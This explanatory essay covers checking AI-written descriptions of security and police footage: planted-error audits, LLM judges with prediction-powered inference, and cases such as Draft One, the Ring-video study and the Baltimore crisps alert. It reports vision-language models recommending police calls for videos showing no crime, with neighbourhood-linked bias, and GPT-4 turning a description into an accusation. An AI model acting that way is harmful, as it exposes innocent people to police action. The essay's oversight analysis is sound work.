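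One way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors. The organiser copies records that several people have already confirmed, changes a detail in each copy, and mixes the copies into the checkers' sample. A grey jacket might become blue, or an empty hand might hold a torch. If the checkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. From this uncertainty alone, the corrected estimate could range from 5.2 to 6.9 per cent, again assuming that the checkers reject no correct records.

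Planted errors can also make the checkers look better at finding errors than they usually are, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. The checkers found 51 wrong records in the month's sample of 600, so adding 50 planted errors would nearly double the number they come across. The organiser should also keep planted errors in the copies, because any that got into the real log would be false details the organiser had introduced.

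Axon offers an option that tests officers in a similar way by inserting absurd errors into live drafts. According to Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*, police in Arvada and Westminster, Colorado, switched it off, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge use it. The ACLU (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that the company was "generally getting not-great feedback" about it.

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends research on planting errors of the kind that AI is likely to make. It criticizes Axon's planted errors as unlike real ones, though it adds that their effectiveness needs testing. The criticism seems right, because a flying squirrel stands out to anyone who skims the text, so deleting it doesn't show that the officer compared the rest with the recording. Westword saw more realistic errors at a demonstration of Draft One in Arvada. The draft gave the surname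 Martines, which the caller had spelled out, as "Martinez", and called a vape pen a "bank pen". The officer caught both, but a reader who hadn't heard the call would have had no reason to question the surname.

### Boulder and Oklahoma City

Two American police departments have described their checks on Draft One, which works from audio. Police in Boulder, Colorado, began a trial in January 2024. By September, about 26 officers were using the tool, and the chief, Stephen Redfearn, told the city's oversight panel that the test cases had shown no "problematic issues", according to the news site Boulder Reporting Lab. He later told the COPS Office that the department would audit reports every month, with a first-line supervisor checking that each report matched the body-camera footage.

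Comparing reports with footage is the right basis for an audit. But the published accounts don't state the sample size, how reports are chosen or what counts as an error, and nothing suggests that supervisors watch the footage before reading the report. No results appear to be public. The Federation of American Scientists memo refers to the audit only as something the department "tried".

The City of Boulder acknowledges on its website that drafts can contain mistakes. It cites an Axon study as evidence of quality. In that study, 24 experts scored 120 narratives, some written with Draft One and some without, for comprehensiveness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. The Draft One narratives did better on terminology and equally well on the first three. None of the five scores measures whether a narrative matches the recording.

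Before Oklahoma City put the tool into use, officers wrote their own reports and compared them with the AI versions. Detective Jason Lucas told the COPS Office that about half the AI reports needed no changes and that officers had to add missing information to the others. He did not say how many reports they compared or mention any false details. There may have been none, or the officers may have missed them because they checked the drafts against their own reports and not against the footage.

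A count of officers' changes can't serve as an error rate, because a draft that an officer signed without reading would appear to have no errors. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) presents a similar measure, which compares each draft with the report the officer submitted, as a way to learn how accurate the drafts are, but it has the same problem.

### Letting a second model judge the rest

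People can check 600 records in a month, while a second model could compare all 10,000 with their clips. Its verdicts will contain errors, so its own count of wrong records isn't reliable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show how to combine the two sources in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which extends methods from survey sampling:

estimated rate = judge's rate on unchecked records − (judge's rate on checked records − people's rate on checked records)

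The part in brackets, called the rectifier, measures how far the judge overstates the error rate. Suppose that in another month people check 600 records drawn from all 10,000, without separating day and night, and find that 30 of them, or 5 per cent, are wrong. The judge flags 24 of those 30 and 30 of the 570 correct records, which is 9 per cent of the sample. It also flags 752 of the 9,400 unchecked records, or 8 per cent. The estimated error rate is therefore 8 − (9 − 5) = 4 per cent.

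In this example, the method is less precise than ignoring the judge, whose false alarms add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimated rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on unchecked records − judge's rate on checked records)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.41:

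| Method | Estimate | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People's 600 checks only | 5.0% | ±1.7 points |
| Judge only | 8.0% | ±0.5 points, but centred on the wrong value |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 4.0% | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.41 | 4.6% | ±1.5 points |

The people would have had to check about 860 records to reach the last margin by themselves. As a rule of thumb, the share of human checks that a judge saves is the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive this in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) reach a similar result for comparisons of translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. For a judge that catches 80 per cent of wrong records and flags 5 per cent of correct ones, the formulas give:

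| True error rate | Human checks saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% |

The same judge becomes less useful as the descriptions improve, because its false alarms start to outnumber the real errors. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work finding that a judge only as accurate as the model it judges can at best halve the number of human checks needed.

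A second model can serve as the judge if it receives the frames as well as the text, its version and prompt stay the same all month, and people check a random sample of that month's records. It may well make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the descriptions. If so, its agreement would be weak evidence that a particular detail, such as a crowbar, was in the footage. But the human checks correct the estimate for shared mistakes, so these only reduce how much hand checking the second model saves. If its accuracy differs between day and night, the operator should calculate the correction for each separately.

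The operator also shouldn't tune the judge on the same records that people use to correct it, because it would then look more accurate on those records than it is on the rest. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation of this mistake with 200 checked cases. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 87.1 per cent of the time. Tuning on one part of the cases and correcting on another, in rotation, raised the figure to 94.0 per cent.

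The judge can also help repair the log. In the example, 24 of the 54 records it flagged in the sample were wrong. Checking the 752 flagged records in the rest of the log should therefore turn up about 330 wrong records, compared with about 35 in 752 records picked at random. Around 95 wrong records would remain among those the judge had not flagged.

These extra checks don't belong in the plain average, because they come from records already under suspicion. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check doubtful cases more often and still get an unbiased estimate, by giving less weight to cases that were more likely to be chosen. They found that their basic formula can understate the uncertainty when people check few cases, so they added a correction.

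### When every record needs a check

An error rate describes the whole log and can't show whether a particular entry is true. In the stratified month, a night record had a 15 per cent chance of being in the sample, so checkers who catch 80 per cent of errors had only a 12 per cent chance of finding the invented crowbar. Before anyone uses a record against a person, whether to arrest, charge or dismiss them or to refuse an insurance claim, someone should compare it with the footage.

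A random sample can easily miss rare but serious errors. If five of the 10,000 records contain an invented weapon, a random sample of 600 has only about a 27 per cent chance of including any of them. Checking every record that mentions a weapon would be safer, though it wouldn't reveal real weapons that the model left out.

Some police departments already require a full review. The Colorado Springs Police Department's *Use of Specialized Axon Systems* (2025) requires officers to review the entire text of every Draft One report for accuracy. They may not use the tool for arrest warrants, search warrants or statements of probable cause. They may use it only on recordings they have reviewed in full or recordings of events they know about personally. The policy therefore allows an officer who was at the scene to check the draft from memory, without watching the video.

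Full review also leaves errors behind. If 575 of 10,000 records are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 115 stay in the log. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce this to 23 if the two missed errors independently, but a detail that is too dark for one reviewer is probably too dark for the other. The Colorado Springs order provides for a working group to look at training, policy and system changes twice a year, but it doesn't provide for checking a sample of finished reports. Without such a sample, a department can't tell how many errors are in the reports its officers sign.

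## Keeping model output out of enforcement decisions

A department can limit the harm from errors in its reports even if it doesn't know how many there are. It can let staff use a model's description to find footage but require every stop, arrest, charge, fine or dismissal to rest on evidence that a person has examined independently.

Evidence independently supports an action if it would still justify the action after the AI description, and everything derived from it, is removed from the file. The clip stays in, even if the description led the guard to it, because anyone can watch it. The guard's witness statement comes out if he knows about the crowbar only from the log. Mustafa and Husain propose a similar rule for body-worn video. Reviewers could use a list of AI-detected events to find footage of a search or a use of force, but the list could not inform an arrest or a disciplinary finding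 without independent human and legal review.

### From alert to decision

Under this rule, the car park's camera system could keep its descriptions in a search index, apart from the incident files. Staff could search the index, but a file sent to a manager or the police would contain the clip and no model text. The operator would still keep the text, since a defence lawyer may need it later.

The system can alert the guard, but it can't call the police or issue a penalty. The alert gives only a camera and a time, so the guard watches the clip before reading any description. If he wants to take action, he fills in a form:

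| Field | Entry | What the software rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Report an attempted break-in to the police | An action with no offence or rule named |
| Footage | Camera 4, 2.14.05 to 2.14.50 am | A link to a description or summary |
| What the footage shows | A person with a long object walks between two cars and touches neither | Wording copied from the model's output |
| Other evidence | No damage to either car | Documents based on the description |
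| Decision and name | No report; the guard's full name | A shared account or a blank |

The software also records which seconds of the clip the guard played, at what speed, and whether he had opened the description first. A supervisor can then see that someone signed after playing four seconds out of 45. The log can't show whether he was paying attention, and a guard who has read "crowbar" in the description can still repeat it in his own account. No published study seems to have tested a workflow like this, so an operator would have to plant errors in the descriptions to find out whether it works.

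### Asking models whether to call the police

A camera company could go further and let the model recommend an action. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this with 928 Ring home-camera videos that their owners had shared publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person, and paid annotators classed 39 per cent of the videos as thefts or break-ins. The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to three models, which newer ones have long since replaced, and asked each model three times whether a crime was happening and three times whether the police should be called.

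| Share of answers | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Call the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Call the police, in videos without a crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the question about calling the police about 80 per cent of the time, and its figures exclude those refusals. The models rarely identified a crime but often recommended calling the police anyway. Jain suggests in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, that the developers may have restricted what the models can say about crime.

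The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different answers about the police for 30 per cent of the videos, Gemini and Claude for 65 per cent, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77 per cent. These figures overstate outright contradiction, because "it depends" counts as different from both "yes" and "no", and Claude hedged in 44 per cent of its answers. But chance explains little of the disagreement, since a single model changed its answer between runs for fewer than 10 per cent of videos.

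The models' recommendations to call the police were weak evidence of a crime. In the published counts, Gemini recommended calling the police in about 58 per cent of answers on crime videos and 38.5 per cent of answers on the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For Claude, the ratio was about 1.1. If one clip in 100 showed a crime, a recommendation from Gemini would raise the chance that a clip showed one from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

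GPT-4 and Gemini recommended the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after the researchers allowed for the type of activity, the time of day and other factors. The researchers had not told the models where the videos came from. The person's skin tone did not make the models more likely to recommend the police. Among crime videos alone, however, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white areas. Race can also affect the description itself. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fraser and Kiritchenko, who found that captions of AI-generated crime scenes were more likely to include invented weapons when the person was a Black man.

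Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The closest recent test, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), used only text. Eleven language models set the priority of emergency calls. Details about a person's race, gender or religious appearance had little effect when the call described violence in progress (an average of 0.015 on the study's scale), but a larger one in nine ambiguous situations, such as loitering (0.207). Most camera alerts are probably closer to loitering than to violence in progress.

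Keeping the model out of the final decision does not remove this kind of bias. Suppose 20 thefts happen in each of two districts, and the software flags 80 per cent of them for human review in one district and 40 per cent in the other. Even if the reviewers judge every clip correctly, the police arrest 16 thieves in the first district and eight in the second, so a thief in the first district is twice as likely to be arrested. An operator can detect this bias only by also checking clips that the software did not flag.

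### What an accurate description leaves open

A model may correctly describe a man carrying a crowbar between two cars at night, but whether he has committed an offence usually depends on what he meant to do, which the picture doesn't show. He may own one of the cars and have just freed a jammed wheel.

A model can go from describing a person to accusing them. GPT-4 described a person in one video as standing near a door and reading some papers, and said that no crime was taking place. When asked whether to call the police about the same video, it said yes, because the person was checking "what looks like someone else's mail". The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. *FairLens* (2026), a set of test questions for VLMs, includes one on whether security staff would be likely to stop the person in a picture. Even a correct answer would only describe how security staff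 tend to behave, which is not a reason to stop anyone.

American law makes a similar distinction for human informants. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found a man in a plaid shirt, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful, because an accurate account of someone's appearance doesn't show that the caller knew about a crime. Similarly, if someone's red jacket matches an AI description, that doesn't show that the person had the crowbar it also mentions.

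In workplaces too, an accurate description may not show who is at fault. "Worker without a helmet in the loading area" may be true of someone whose supervisor had told him to take it off. Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, who helped test models on police video, told Princeton Engineering that a model might report a gun or a fight, but that working out who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one".

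### Face recognition and the contaminated line-up

Police forces have tried a rule like this with face recognition. The software compares a face from a camera with a collection of photographs and returns the most similar ones. Many departments treat a match only as an investigative lead. In Detroit, the report of a match carried a warning that the match was not probable cause for arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

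The line-up was weak as a second piece of evidence because the software had searched a large collection for the face most like the one in the video. Anyone comparing the line-up with that video was likely to choose the same face. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.

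Descriptions could contaminate evidence in the same way. If the police stop a man because the log mentions a red jacket, and then ask the guard who read the log whether this is the man, the guard will probably recognise the jacket. The comparison is limited because face recognition leads to a named person, while a description of clothing doesn't. At least nine wrongful arrests have been documented in the United States, but they don't give an error rate for face recognition because nobody knows how many searches the police have run.

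### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police drew guns on 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after a security system flagged his packet of crisps as a possible gun. The system, Omnilert, is an object detector, not a VLM. It searches camera frames for things that look like firearms and sends staff an image without a written description. The case is therefore not evidence about invented descriptions, but it does show that people can still act on a warning after it has been corrected.

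Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that the alert about a possible gun went out at 7.04 pm, and that two school safety officials and a police liaison officer had reviewed and cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7.23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That report presented the gun as definite, although the three reviewers had already ruled it out.

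People looked at the image at several points. The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that Omnilert's staff checked the image and passed it on because it closely resembled a gun. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The Banner also reports that a state inspector general found the principal had opened the link in a text message and enlarged the image, which could make someone miss the cancellation text. She noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

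Allen and three friends sued in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026), the complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, it also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the school system has said she did not know about it. A log of what she had opened might settle whether she knew.

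The alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to the complaint. Yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the county's thousands of alerts had required staff to contact the police. The lawsuit treats the other 99 per cent as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. Some may have been correct detections of harmless things, such as a police officer's own gun. Even so, the 90 per cent rating should not be taken as the chance that a student is armed.

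The inspector general found no bias in the software, which does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students, but that concern is about people's decisions. Software that ignores race can still produce more false alarms for some groups, which only a comparison of error rates would reveal.

Several people did look, so requiring a human to look would not have prevented this. The school system needed a way to ensure that the alert stayed cancelled. The link in the original text could have opened a page marked "cancelled", and the precinct could have asked who had confirmed the gun and on what basis. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

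### Oversight duties and providers' terms

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties, like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, start in December 2027. They may not cover a tool that only describes footage for the police, but they more clearly cover one that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

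The Act has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt the police. For most other high-risk systems, the Act requires that a human overseer be able to overrule the output, but the overseer can still accept a description without opening the clip.

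European data-protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. The court has not ruled on camera descriptions, but by analogy, an employer who disciplines everyone the camera log names may be making automated decisions even if a manager signs each letter.

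Providers' contracts also restrict the use of model output in enforcement decisions. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including law enforcement and employment. Google's policy required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas. Anthropic's policy prohibited using its models to decide on parole or sentencing. Providers often revise these terms, so customers have to check the current version.

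None of these terms specified what a reviewer must look at. They also bind the company that buys access to the model, and a guard who uses that company's camera software may never have seen them. The provider can close an account if someone breaks the terms, but that doesn't help a worker who has already lost his job.

### When the weapon may be real

Omnilert's defence of its system is that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is the best argument against a slow procedure. If failing to respond to a real gun does h times as much harm as sending armed officers to a harmless person, sending them is worthwhile when the chance of a real gun exceeds

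1 / (1 + h)

The threshold is 1 per cent when h is 99 and 0.1 per cent when h is 999. At the lower threshold, automatic dispatch would pass the test if one alert in 200 (0.5 per cent) were real.

But a school can also have someone check first. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 50 real guns, and reviewers confirm 48 of those and 2 per cent of the rest:

| Procedure | Armed responses | Real guns among them | Real guns missed |
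|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic dispatch | 10,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Quick human check | 247 | 48 | 2 |

The check prevents 9,751 needless armed responses, but it misses two guns and delays the response to the other 48. In Baltimore County, the review took about two minutes. A school can lock its doors without waiting for the review to finish and unlock them afterwards.

The suppliers themselves accept a human check. The founder of VOLT AI, a rival system, says that a person confirms each event before it reaches the school or the emergency services, according to The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*. In February 2026, a student shot a classmate at a high school in Montgomery County, Maryland, the day after officials announced a trial of VOLT AI. The trial had not begun, so the shooting doesn't show whether the software would have helped. Automatic detection doesn't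 guarantee safety either. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert missed a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day in Baltimore County. If three people spent two minutes on each, the work would total 72 minutes a day. The larger expense is probably having trained staff available in the evening, on top of a three-year, $2.6 million contract.

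Reviewing recorded footage takes far more time. In a year-long London trial cited by Mustafa and Husain, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, and prosecutors often could not view what they needed. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Brighente and Conti, 2026) describes manual inspection of surveillance footage as slow and error-prone, and proposes a VLM that retrieves frames for a person to examine. The rule allows this, and requires someone to watch only the clips that an action is based on. Mustafa and Husain warn that checking could still use up much of the time saved.

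Reviewers also misread footage, and sometimes the model will be right when they are wrong. This is a reason to let a description count in favour of the person on camera. If a guard sees a crowbar and the model reports an umbrella, someone should check the footage again before anyone acts.

A protective response aims to prevent immediate harm, and a quick look by a trained person may be enough to start one. An arrest, charge, fine or dismissal deals with what someone has already done, so there is usually time to examine the evidence. Once officers have made the scene safe, any further search or arrest should depend on what they found there, not on the alert. Sending armed officers may be meant as protection, but it should be treated more like a punitive measure because pointing a gun at a teenager can do irreversible harm.

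### Evidence for relaxing the rule

Many countries fine drivers based on speed camera readings. A speed camera measures one defined quantity, technicians can test it against a known speed, and the driver can challenge the result. A VLM that describes clothing, objects and actions in open-ended text does not yet meet any of these conditions.

A narrower use might be acceptable, such as a car park sending automatic parking charges based on a model that only has to report whether a car is in a marked bay. The operator could test that one claim on its own cameras, by day and by night, and repeat the test after every update. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks without an error. Drivers would also need access to the clip and a way to appeal to a person who had not seen the model's answer.

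Error rates for descriptions would not be enough to judge their use in arrests and dismissals, because the harm comes from the final decision. Researchers would have to randomly assign cases to the existing procedure or a looser one, then compare wrongful actions, missed offences and delays, with separate results for different groups of people. Real cases involving guns are too rare to show how many a system misses, so testers would have to stage them. A system that found 28 of 30 staged guns could still have a true detection rate between about 79 and 98 per cent.
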